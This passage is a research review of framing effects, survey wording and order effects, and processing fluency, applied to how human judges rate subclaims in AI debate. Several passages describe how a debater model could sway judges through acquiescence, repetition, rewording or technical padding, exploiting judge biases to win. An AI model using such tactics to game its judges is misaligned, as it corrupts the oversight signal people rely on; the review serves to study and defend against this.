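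Splitting a decision can also lead people to a result that none of them would choose as a whole. In another problem, 150 people made two choices side by side, one between gains and the other between losses. Most people (73%) chose a pair that amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the pair that amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined bets to another 86 people, all of them picked the better one. This is a reason to combine subclaims with an explicit algorithm rather than rely on a judge's overall impression.

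### Three types of framing

Other researchers applied the word "framing" to many different experiments. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, divided them into three types:

- Risky-choice framing describes the outcomes of a certain and a risky option as gains or losses, as in the disease problem.
- Attribute framing describes one property of a thing in positive or negative terms. Ground beef can be 80% lean or 20% fat.
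- Goal framing describes the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it, usually in order to persuade people to do it.

Attribute framing is the kind of framing closest to rewording a subclaim. A debater who wants the bridge open can say that 97% of the welds are sound, and an opponent can say that 3% are defective. Prospect theory does not cover this case, because the judge is not choosing between a certain option and a risky one. The usual explanation is that a positive label brings positive associations to mind.

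Framing experiments only partly match the task of judging a debate. Experiments on attribute framing generally ask how good something is, while a judge at the bottom of a debate decides whether a statement is true, and the two statements about the welds are true in exactly the same circumstances. Associations can have more influence when someone has to decide whether welds in that condition are good enough. Risky-choice framing is closer to the final decision to open or close the bridge, and goal framing is closer to an appeal such as "if you close the bridge, the town will lose its supply route".

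Much of the research on framing compares versions that emphasize different considerations, rather than equivalent descriptions. For example, one article might treat welfare payments as a humanitarian matter and another as a matter of government spending. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, in which about 60% studied this emphasis framing and only about 20% studied equivalent wordings. There is therefore less evidence about rewording than the size of the literature suggests.

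### Replications of the disease problem

The effect is real but smaller than in the 1981 result. Researchers usually report its size as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with 0.2 counting as small and 0.5 as medium. In 1998 Kühberger combined more than 200 results from many kinds of framing task, covering about 30,000 people, and found an average *d* of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger updated the analysis in 2018 and estimated *d* at 0.52 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour significant results.

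Kühberger takes the increase as a sign that publication bias is not a problem in this field. That argument is weak by itself, since the newer analysis also covered newer studies. A better argument comes from the Many Labs project, which counted every laboratory's result, whatever it was. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem with 6,271 people in 36 samples. The effect was 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original study. It was significant in 86% of the samples, and the differences between samples were no larger than chance would produce. The effect differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between the United States and other countries.

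In percentages, a *d* of 0.60 is roughly the difference between 36% and 64%. Another meta-analysis by Kühberger and colleagues, from 1999, covered more than 40 studies that closely resembled the disease problem. On average, 63% of participants chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. This 22-point shift is less than half the original 50 points, but it is still very large by the standards of debate theory. If rewording moved the answers to subclaims this much, the limit of *K* × δ on the change in the conclusion would exceed 100 points at *K* = 5 and would no longer rule out any change.

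The effect also persists when the story changes. Kühberger describes a 2022 project by DeKay and colleagues that varied many features of the problem at once. The stakes were human lives, animals, crops or money, the amounts ranged from a tenth of the usual number to ten times as many, and some of the options were unequal in expected value. The average shift was about 26 points. It changed little with most of these features but was smaller when the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Steiger and Kühberger found effects from 0.16 to 0.91 across a wider range of tasks and designs.

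The information that a description leaves out matters much more than the story. In the usual version, the description of the certain option states only half of its outcome, "200 people will be saved", while the description of the gamble states both halves. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested all 81 pairings of nine gain descriptions with nine loss descriptions. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults and a plan registered before the analysis.

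In the standard comparison, 23.8% chose the gamble when they read about gains and 47.5% when they read about losses. This 24-point shift agrees well with earlier estimates, but it did not reverse the majority choice, which was the certain option both times. When the descriptions were complete, giving both halves of the outcomes for both options, the shares were 25.0% and 34.9%. Several smaller studies had found no effect with complete descriptions, and DeKay suggests that they may have had too few participants to detect one.

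A writer could push the result a long way in either direction by choosing which half of each option's outcome to mention. In one pairing, the gain version mentioned only the good side of the certain option and the bad side of the gamble, and the loss version did the opposite. The share choosing the gamble rose from 11.3% in the gain version to 82.3% in the loss version. Reversing the omissions reversed the effect, with 62.0% choosing the gamble in the gain version and 20.7% in the loss version. A debater would gain more from this sort of omission than from replacing "saved" with "die". Critics argue that incomplete descriptions are not really equivalent, and the smaller effect with complete descriptions partly supports them. The shift of about 10 points that remains with complete descriptions is a better estimate of the effect of wording alone in this problem.

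Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, gave the problem to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 as a choice about loosening COVID-19 restrictions, and found a difference of only about 5 points between the versions, which was not significant. One possible reason is that people think more carefully about a real danger. But respondents who knew someone who had died of the disease showed a larger difference, about 20 points, though there were too few of them to be sure. Gaines also worded the gain version as saving 200 "of those 600 people", which makes the number of deaths easier to work out. Most of the 11 other pandemic replications that Gaines collected found an effect at least as large as the one in Many Labs, but none found one as large as the original.

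### Seeing one wording or both

In most of these experiments each person read only one wording, so the flip rate is unknown, but it must be at least as large as the verdict shift. If a share *p* chooses the gamble under one wording and a share *q* under the other, the flip rate is at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. These limits assume that reading one version would not affect a person's answer to the other.

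| Experiment | Verdict shift | Possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, disease problem | 50 points | 50% to 94% |
| McNeil and colleagues, lung cancer | 26 points | 26% to 62% |
| DeKay, standard descriptions | 24 points | 24% to 71% |
| DeKay, complete descriptions | 10 points | 10% to 60% |

The ranges are too wide to show how many individuals are sensitive to wording. DeKay warns against assuming that a difference between groups holds for individuals.

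People who read both wordings may remember the first and try to be consistent, so an experiment that presents them side by side may underestimate how much wording affects a judge who sees only one. People seem to find the inconsistency embarrassing. Gaines quotes Kahneman's recollection that public-health officials responded with "embarrassed silence" when they learned that, as a group, their choices in the disease problem had changed with the wording.

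Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) dealt with this by leaving a week between sessions. Each of 102 participants saw both wordings of all three types of framing, and the difference between a person's two scores measured that person's sensitivity. Wyszynski and Diederich (2022), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, instead gave the same people many versions of the disease problem, varying the disease, numbers, probabilities and time limit. A person who answers dozens of similar questions is less likely to remember any one of them. Framing effects still appeared, though their size differed from person to person.

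The meta-analyses also compared studies in which each person saw only one wording with studies in which each person saw both. According to Kühberger, most such differences in method changed the size of the effect, but not dramatically, and none eliminated it. So people can contradict themselves even when they have seen both wordings.

In a 2001 study, the political scientist James Druckman put both descriptions into a single question. The certain option stated that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, and participants split about evenly between it and the gamble. An opponent in a debate might do something similar by restating a claim in the other terms. The result may not be general, however, because Gaines found that a similar combined version made the certain option more popular than either separate wording did.

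### Which effects last and which shrink

Risky-choice framing in its standard form thus reliably shifts choices by roughly 22 to 28 points, about half the shift found in the 1981 study. The estimate for moral judgments is similar. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found a *d* of 0.50 when each person saw one wording, but they found evidence of publication bias, so the true figure is probably lower.

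Li and Feldman (2025) included some of Tversky and Kahneman's other problems in a large replication, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*. In one, people decide whether to buy a $10 theatre ticket after losing either their ticket or a $10 note. In another, they decide whether to travel 20 minutes to save $5 on an item that costs $15 or $125. Reviewers approved the plan before Li and Feldman collected any data, and about 500 people answered each of the 17 problems. Eleven of the original findings held up, three had mixed support and three had none.

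Goal framing has much smaller effects. Kühberger reports effects on persuasion of about 0.10, and a review of 24 randomised trials on cancer prevention and screening found almost no lasting influence on what people thought or intended to do. The claim that employees work harder when a bonus is described as money they could lose also has little support outside the laboratory. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* reports an effect of 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments and 0.02 in real workplaces.

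The evidence on attribute framing, the type most relevant to subclaims, mostly shows an effect but is thin. Kühberger knew of only one meta-analysis, which was limited to food. It covered 25 studies and found an overall effect of 0.47, but positive descriptions strongly affected people's attitudes to a food (0.82) and barely affected their intentions (0.05). The effect also shrinks or disappears once people have tasted the product. A debate judge usually can't inspect the welds and has to rely on the debaters' descriptions of them.

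## Evidence from opinion surveys on wording and order

Pollsters began measuring the effects of wording about 40 years before Tversky and Kahneman published the disease problem. In a split-ballot experiment, they divide a sample into random halves and ask each half a different version of a question. Because the halves are random, a difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the wording. This difference is the verdict shift, measured in survey answers instead of verdicts. If opinion is evenly divided and each half has 1,000 people, the margin of error for the difference is about 4 percentage points, so detecting the effect of a synonym may take many thousands of people.

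### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which half of a sample was asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. As Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% of the first group would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second would forbid them.

The two questions are logically equivalent, since a country that does not allow a speech forbids it. But "forbid" sounds harsh, and "allow" can suggest approval. Hippler and Schwarz, in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute the gap to people who are indifferent to the issue and answer no to both questions because they don't want to forbid the speech or endorse it. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation. Bregje Holleman's *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reaches a compatible conclusion,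 that people translate similar attitudes into different answers and that both questions measure the attitude equally well. If so, the wording changes people's answers but not their attitudes, which would not help in debate, where only the answer enters the training signal.

The gap between "forbid" and "allow" wordings varies a lot between topics. Frankovic reports that in New Zealand in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. In an American survey the same year, 19% would forbid marriages between black and white people and 32% would not allow them, but 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. Holleman's meta-analysis of the research since 1940, *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999), found that the effect was large on average and varied very widely.

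The population may matter less than the topic. The Many Labs project repeated Rugg's question in 36 samples from ten countries and found the same effect, according to Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*

### Welfare and assistance to the poor

The General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, has included split-ballot experiments on government spending since 1984. Interviewers name 11 areas and ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each. Half the sample hears the standard names and the other half hears alternatives. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) combined about 29,300 interviews from 15 surveys. The last column gives the difference between the halves in the share answering "too little".

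| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | 0.1 |
| Foreign aid | Assistance to other countries | under 1 |
| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | 0.7 |
| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | 1.0 |
| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | 1.3 |
| Improving the nation's education system | Education | 4.0 |
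| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | 6.4 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | 7.0 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 |
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | 43.7 |

The share of people who wanted more spending was 38 to 47 points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor" in every survey. The gap was still 43 points in AP-NORC (2020), where 62% of Americans thought the country spent too little on assistance to the poor and 19% thought it spent too little on welfare.

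"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" mean different things, so this famous result is not evidence about rewording. To Americans, "welfare" refers to particular government programmes and may bring to mind waste and undeserving recipients, while "assistance to the poor" can cover almost any kind of help. The wordings about crime also differ in content, since only one includes the claim that crime is rising. That wording's advantage shrank after 1994, as crime fell, and Smith suggests that more people may have noticed the claim was false.

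The pairs closest in meaning are mostly at the top of the table. Replacing "foreign aid" with "assistance to other countries" moved answers by less than a point, although "foreign aid" is also a politically charged term. The median difference across the 11 pairs is 4 points. The mean is higher, at about 9, because the cities and welfare pairs account for more than two thirds of the total. Frankovic, who directed surveys for CBS News, likewise describes double-digit differences as the exception.

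Adding a word to a question can change people's answers even when it adds no facts. In 1974, 65.8% of Americans said that a person who opposed religion should be "allowed to speak" in their town, and 71.7% said so when asked about allowing the person "the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries and found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands but not in the other six. They argue that the word "freedom" increases support only where people especially value freedom. A debater who learns that a word persuades one group of judges may therefore gain nothing by using it with another.

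### The order of the options

People tend to favour options near the start of a written list and options near the end of a spoken one. For the 1984 General Social Survey, interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked them to choose the three most desirable. Some people saw the list in reverse. Honesty was chosen by 65.7% of people when it was third on the card and 48.4% when it was eleventh. The share choosing good manners fell from 26.4% when it was at the top to 10.1% when it was at the bottom. People were not assigned to the two groups perfectly at random, but the group that saw the standard order was better educated, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

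A judge choosing between two debaters has only two options. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls in which people also chose between two options. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when it came last instead of first. The last option had a significant advantage in 19.2% of the experiments, and the first in 1.8%. The effect was larger for questions that were hard to understand, for options that were complete sentences, and late in a long interview.

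Even a two-point advantage would matter in training if one side always came last. Holbrook and colleagues recommend rotating the options, and developers can do the same with the two sides of a debate. Rotation evens out the advantage on average, but order may still affect individual verdicts. The debaters' speaking order may have a separate effect.

### Agreement and earlier questions

People also tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, one group judged the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group judged the reverse. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that 59.6% agreed with the first statement but only 43.2% disagreed with the second. Unless more than a few people gave no answer,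 most of each group must have agreed with the statement they were given, even though the two statements were opposites.

The direction of the bias depends on the words. For "forbid" and "allow", people say no too often, while most studies of other word pairs find that they say yes too often. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) tested 13 pairs of opposites in 12 Dutch experiments with about 200 people each. Participants read a text, such as an appeal to quit smoking or an advertisement for a credit card, and then some rated how "personal" it was, for example, and others how "impersonal". Ratings were 0.59 points more favourable with the negative word, on a scale of about seven points. The effect was consistent for five of the 13 pairs but not for the other eight, which included "clear" and "unclear".

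These experiments resemble debate more closely than most surveys do, because people read a text before judging it. But the texts stayed the same, so the results apply to how developers word the question they put to a judge, such as whether they ask if the bridge is "safe" or "unsafe", and not to how a debater words an argument.

Earlier questions can affect answers more than the wording of the question does. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters when asked this question first. The figure was 73% among those first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that the first question reminds people of fairness, so after claiming a right for their own side, they feel they should grant it to the other. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) repeated the experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic and found a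 shift of 25.5 points. In Many Labs, the effect was significant in only 36% of the samples but clear when the researchers combined them.

Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, tested two other order effects with 25,640 people in 12 countries. One involves a question about whether the law should let a married woman have an abortion if she wants no more children. In 1979, support among Americans was 12.6 points lower if they had just answered a question about abortion in cases where the baby is likely to have a serious defect. One explanation is contrast, since not wanting another child may seem a weaker reason next to a serious defect. The drop was 10.2 and 5.5 points in two newer American samples, though the second was not statistically significant. It was about 21 points in both German samples, but there was no effect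 in Japan.

A judge who rates several subclaims in a row may be open to the same influences. For example, after reading about a severe crack in another bridge, the judge might see a minor crack in this one as harmless. The judge might also be too lenient about every later subclaim, so the errors would be correlated.

### Satisficing and the sampling of considerations

Jon Krosnick, a social psychologist, attributes many of these effects to satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. A careful respondent interprets the question, searches memory, combines what comes to mind and reports the result. A satisficing respondent takes less care at each step and stops at the first answer that seems good enough, which on a written list is often an early option. In an interview, each new option interrupts thinking about the one before, so the last option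 gets the most thought.

The theory predicts that satisficing increases with question difficulty and decreases with the respondent's ability and motivation. The Gallup data fit this well. The last option gained 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.57 among those who had attended college. Hard questions increased the effect in the less educated groups but barely changed it in the most educated group.

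Satisficing explains question-order effects less well. Stark and colleagues found that these effects were no stronger among less educated people, and connecting one question with another takes some effort. In 1992, the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman suggested a different account, in which most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues but hold a mixture of considerations, which are reasons for deciding one way or the other. A question brings a few of these to mind, and the answer is roughly their average. Wording and earlier questions matter because they affect which considerations come to mind. "Welfare" may bring up waste, and a question about American reporters brings up fairness. The account also implies that people will sometimes answer the same question differently because they happen to think of different things.

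A simple model shows how much one word could change verdicts. Suppose 60% of the considerations a judge might think of suggest the bridge is safe, and the judge draws three at random and follows the majority. The verdict is "safe" 65% of the time. If a word in the question always brings up one unfavourable consideration, only the other two are random. Both must then be favourable for a "safe" verdict, which happens 36% of the time, a drop of 29 points. If the judge draws nine considerations instead of three, the same word lowers the share of "safe" verdicts from 73% to 59%, about half as large a drop.

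### From survey answers to debate verdicts

The two theories make different predictions about how people answer after reading an argument. Survey respondents usually draw only on what they already know, whereas a debate gives a judge many more considerations. If Zaller and Feldman are right, a single word should affect the verdict less after a debate, provided that the debate includes considerations from both sides and the judge weighs them. Satisficing suggests the opposite, because long and technical debates are hard to follow. A judge who stops reading carefully halfway through may rely on the wording or the order of the sides.

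Survey respondents may also have less reason to think hard, and many have no opinion at all. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments in which about 30% of people gave opinions on proposed laws that hardly any of them could have heard of. When the question included a "no opinion" option, the figure fell to 10% or less. A judge who has to pick one of two debaters has no such option, so if the judge is indifferent after the debate, a difference as slight as "forbid" versus "allow" may settle the verdict. Developers could let judges report that they are undecided, or ask them for a probability.

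Most of these experiments are about opinions, while debate judges mainly decide questions of fact. Wording should affect answers to factual questions less, but it can still affect them. Kalton and Schuman report an experiment in which interviewers asked whether a family's income was above each of a series of amounts. The share of people reporting an income of at least $15,000 was 37.5% when the series went up from $5,000 and 63.7% when it went down from $25,000, although these people presumably had some idea of what they earned.

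Researchers can also learn more from a split ballot when the question is one of fact. Kalton and Schuman point out that, with opinions, the method shows only that two wordings give different results, not which is better. If researchers know whether the bridge is safe, they can see which wording leads more judges to the right verdict.

Acquiescence may be the most serious of these effects for debate, because debaters write the subclaims. Developers can ask half the judges whether the bridge is safe and the other half whether it is unsafe, but they cannot reverse a debater's sentences as easily. If judges tend to agree with whatever statement they read, Alice could exploit this in the same way as the bias toward positive-sounding claims that Charlie Steiner raised. Even an effect a quarter the size of the 16-point gap in the crime experiment, if repeated on every subclaim, would be a systematic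 error that asking more judges would not remove.

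## How ease of reading and presentation affect judgments of truth

Judges may be more likely to agree with a statement that feels easy to read and understand. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency, and clear print, familiar words and repetition all increase it. Schwarz (2018) argues that people rely on it when they judge both beauty and truth, so a sentence that feels easy to read is likely to strike them as both beautiful and true. Fluency experiments resemble debate more than most framing experiments do, because participants decide whether statements are true instead of choosing the option they prefer.

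### Why ease might feel like truth

The usual explanation is that people learn from experience that true statements tend to be easier to process than false ones, for example because they have seen the true ones before. Clear print makes both true and false sentences easier to read, so readers who do not realize that the ease comes from the print may take it as a sign of truth.

The association can be useful. Suppose half of all statements are true, and 60% of the true ones feel easy to read but only 40% of the false ones do. A statement that feels easy is then 60% likely to be true, and a reader who knows nothing else about it should lean toward accepting it. If someone makes false statements as easy to read as true ones, a statement that feels easy is only 50% likely to be true, but readers may still treat it as 60% likely.

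If people have learned to associate ease with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Christian Unkelbach tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) by training participants on statements in which ease signalled falsehood. Afterwards they rated easier statements as less true, and training with print colours also changed how they judged repeated statements. But Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found the association harder to reverse with repetition than with colour, and what people learned from colour did not carry over to repetition. Judges who get feedback on their verdicts might therefore learn to distrust one source of ease but still be misled by another.

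### Repetition

People rate a statement as more true when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the experiment that began this research, in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, participants judged a mixture of old and new statements. They rated the old ones as more valid, whether or not they were true.

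Researchers measure the illusory truth effect either by comparing a person's two ratings of the same statement or by comparing ratings of repeated and new statements. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies and found effects of about 0.39 standard deviations by the first method and 0.53 by the second. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Ye and colleagues cite a review in which 96% of studies reported significant results, a possible sign of publication bias. After they corrected for this bias, the effect was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

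Pfänder and Altay (2025) found in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* that people rate true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. Repeating a claim raises its perceived truth by about a third as much, and by less for news headlines, where Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.17.

Repetition can make a statement seem truer even when the wording changes. In 16 results where the second version kept only the gist of the first, the effect was 0.63, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition, though the difference was not significant. This fits the idea that familiar content matters more than familiar wording. It also fits referential theory, a rival account in which repetition strengthens the links between concepts in memory until the claim seems coherent. On either account, a debater could benefit from repeating a subclaim in different words.

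### Print contrast and fonts

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether ease of reading alone makes statements seem true by changing only the colour of the print. They had 229 students judge 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, and others were in harder-to-read colours such as yellow. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance and the harder-to-read ones true at chance level. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

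The effect of colour contrast on perceived truth may not exist. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which contrast made no difference to perceived truth, even when a clear statement followed several faint ones. Participants did read the clear statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier. Adding these results to the published ones weakened the evidence for the effect. This is a problem for the simple theory that easier reading makes statements seem truer, because no other experiment isolates ease of reading so cleanly.

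Hard-to-read fonts do not seem to make people reason more carefully. In a 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues, 40 students solved more trick mathematics problems when the print was hard to read. But Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. Developers therefore probably won't get more careful verdicts by giving judges a hard-to-read font.

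### Rhyme and choice of words

Rhyme can make a saying seem more accurate. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) replaced one rhyming word in each of 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings with a synonym, so that "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students rated how accurately each saying described human behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 9. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two sets of altered versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. When asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate in general, all 60 students said no.

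A gap of more than a point is large for a one-word edit, but some of it may come from the replacement words. "Great spenders are bad loaners" is clumsy, and "Great buyers are bad lenders" arguably makes a different claim from the original, which was about spenders, although the 20 students in a pilot test saw no difference in meaning. The students also found the altered sayings just as easy to understand, so it is not clear that fluency explains the result.

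Other elegant patterns have much weaker effects. *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty* (Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues, 2020) tested sentences that repeat their words in reverse order, like "all for one, one for all". Across four studies with 797 people, this pattern raised accuracy ratings by between 0.04 and 0.20 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that people find concretely worded statements truer, but two later replications with more than 200 people each found effects of about 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero.

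"A is more than B" means the same as "B is less than A", yet people often find the first version more convincing. In *More is easier?*, Skylark (2021) asked 433 British adults how far they agreed with ten statements such as "Farming causes more environmental damage than manufacturing does". Average agreement on a seven-point scale was 4.00 when the statements used "more" and 3.42 when they used "less", a difference of 1.10 standard deviations.

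That figure is larger than the effect the wording would have on a single verdict. Averaging ten answers removes most of the random differences between people, so the same shift is larger when measured in standard deviations. On the first statement alone, the shift was 0.69 points, slightly more than the average over all ten, but only 0.45 standard deviations. The same caution applies to many effects in this research, since participants usually judge dozens of statements.

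The "more" advantage also depends on the topic. Skylark had another 432 people judge whether statements about farmland were true, such as the claim that a kilo of dark chocolate takes more land to produce than a kilo of pork, and the choice between "more" and "less" had no effect. The wording can affect factual judgments as well as opinions, though. A further study found a clear effect on true-or-false answers to other environmental statements, and in earlier work by Hoorens and Bruckmüller, people judged 42% of "more" statements about men and women true but only 30% of "less" statements. Where the effect appeared, people also read the "more" versions faster, and this difference in speed accounted for part of the effect. For the farmland statements, reading times hardly differed.

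### Photographs and irrelevant detail

Photographs can make a claim seem truer without providing any evidence for it. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed students the names of celebrities, half of them with a photo of the celebrity at work. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and others "This famous person is dead". When the name was unfamiliar, a photo made students more likely to accept whichever claim they were judging. In another experiment, a picture of macadamia nuts made people more likely to accept the claim that macadamias belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Each of the four experiments had between 48 and 92 participants. Their statistics imply effects of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the difference between each person's answers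 with and without photos.

According to Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), the best-supported explanation for why a related photo makes a claim seem more true is that it makes the ideas in the claim easier to process. Unrelated photos, by contrast, either had no effect or made claims seem less true, depending on what else people saw, in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015). *The photo-truthiness effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) confirmed in six preregistered experiments that photos increase belief, though they reduced it for some statements.

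Most debates contain only text, but text can sometimes raise belief as photos do. In one of the 2012 experiments, Newman and colleagues replaced the photo with a short description of it, mentioning details such as hair colour, occupation and a podium. The description raised belief about as much as the photo did. In a later study of court testimony, however, photos made witnesses more credible but irrelevant text had no significant effect.

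### Long words and technical padding

Fluency theory predicts that needless complexity makes a writer less convincing. Daniel Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) supports this. Oppenheimer replaced words in university application essays with longer synonyms, and readers were less inclined to admit the applicants. Readers also judged a philosopher more intelligent when they read the simpler of two translations of a passage. These experiments measured opinions of the writer, though, not belief in the writer's claims.

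Technical material can have the opposite effect when readers take it for an explanation. Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, added irrelevant statements about the brain to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts and students found bad explanations more satisfying with the additions, but experts did not. A picture of a brain seems to matter much less. A 2008 study found that including one made an article's reasoning seem better, but ten experiments published in 2013 found almost no such effect.

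Irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation longer and harder to read, so ease of reading cannot explain why it persuades people. Non-experts may instead take it as a sign of expertise. When jargon and padding helped one side in the detective-story debates of Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, ease of reading was probably not the reason either.

### What makes judges rely less on ease

Judges need such clues less when they already know the answer. The photographs had a clear effect only on unfamiliar names and difficult trivia. Repetition, however, has been found to increase belief even in statements that contradict what people know. Fazio and colleagues took this to mean that people rely on fluency first and consult their knowledge only when a statement does not feel easy. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this order, reporting two new experiments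 with 324 people that favoured a model in which people use fluency only when they lack the relevant knowledge. Debate is meant for questions on which judges lack that knowledge, so under either model knowledge would give them little protection against the effects of fluency.

Warnings have mostly failed to reduce these effects. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the repetition effect was 0.34 when researchers warned participants before the first reading that some statements might be false and 0.44 when they did not, a difference that was not significant. Skylark's warnings not to rely on how easily a sentence reads made no meaningful difference either. But in a second rhyme study, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh reduced the advantage of rhyme by telling people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. Naming the exact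 feature to ignore may help, but nobody can warn a judge about every feature that a debater might discover. Paying people for accuracy does not remove the repetition effect.

Asking people to judge a statement when they first read it works better. In the studies that did this, the repetition effect was 0.10, compared with 0.42 when people did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they just read. The benefit seems to fade after about two days. A debate judge could easily take this precaution by rating each subclaim when it first appears, as well as at the end.

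More relevant information can completely override the effect of repetition. When participants received a sign at the first reading that a statement was false, repetition made it seem slightly less true (−0.18). Effective signs included hedges such as "it is unlikely that" and unreliable sources. Simple labels had no reliable effect, though only a few studies tested each kind of sign. An opponent's rebuttal might work similarly, but the signs in these experiments usually came from the researchers, and a judge has less reason to trust a debater who is rewarded for winning.

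### Fluent AI text

AI systems can make any claim easy to read with almost no effort. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and found the human one more readable only about 30% of the time, yet they tended to assume the more readable text was the human one. In an experiment in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people gave fluent AI falsehoods an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78. The difference was not significant, and a study of this size could have missed a small one, but there was no sign that people trusted the true text more.

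Presentation also affects judgments. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) varied how fast AI text appears on the screen. Users rated its quality highest at 600 words per minute, slightly above normal reading speed. In a debate, the developer would control the text speed, the print and the use of pictures, and could keep them the same for both sides.

### What a debater could change

The debater still controls repetition, phrasing and added detail. In the bridge argument, a debater could change "the deck bent less than the design allows" to "the design allows the deck to bend more than it did", restate in every speech that the girders have no cracks, or mention that the inspectors worked from a boat under the bridge. None of these edits changes the three subclaims. The evidence for an effect is strongest for repetition. The effect of using "more" instead of "less" would depend on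 the subject, and mentioning the boat might have no effect.

If both debaters write equally well, ease of reading may not favor either one when the judge chooses a side. But when people rate only one debater's subclaims, there is no opposing text to offset its effect. Suppose judges would give each of the three subclaims about the bridge an 85% chance of being true, and smoother writing raises this to 90%. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that the bridge is safe rises from 61% to 73%, even though the judges have learned nothing new about the bridge.

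## The view that changes in wording matter little on average

Researchers who study framing or fluency usually choose wordings that they expect to matter, so their results are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary edit. Persuasion research covers a much wider range of messages, from health leaflets to television advertisements, and generally finds that the choice between two versions of a message makes little difference on average. These versions often differ by far more than a synonym, so replacing "found" with "detected" in the bridge argument should have almost no effect.

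### Thirty choices in message design

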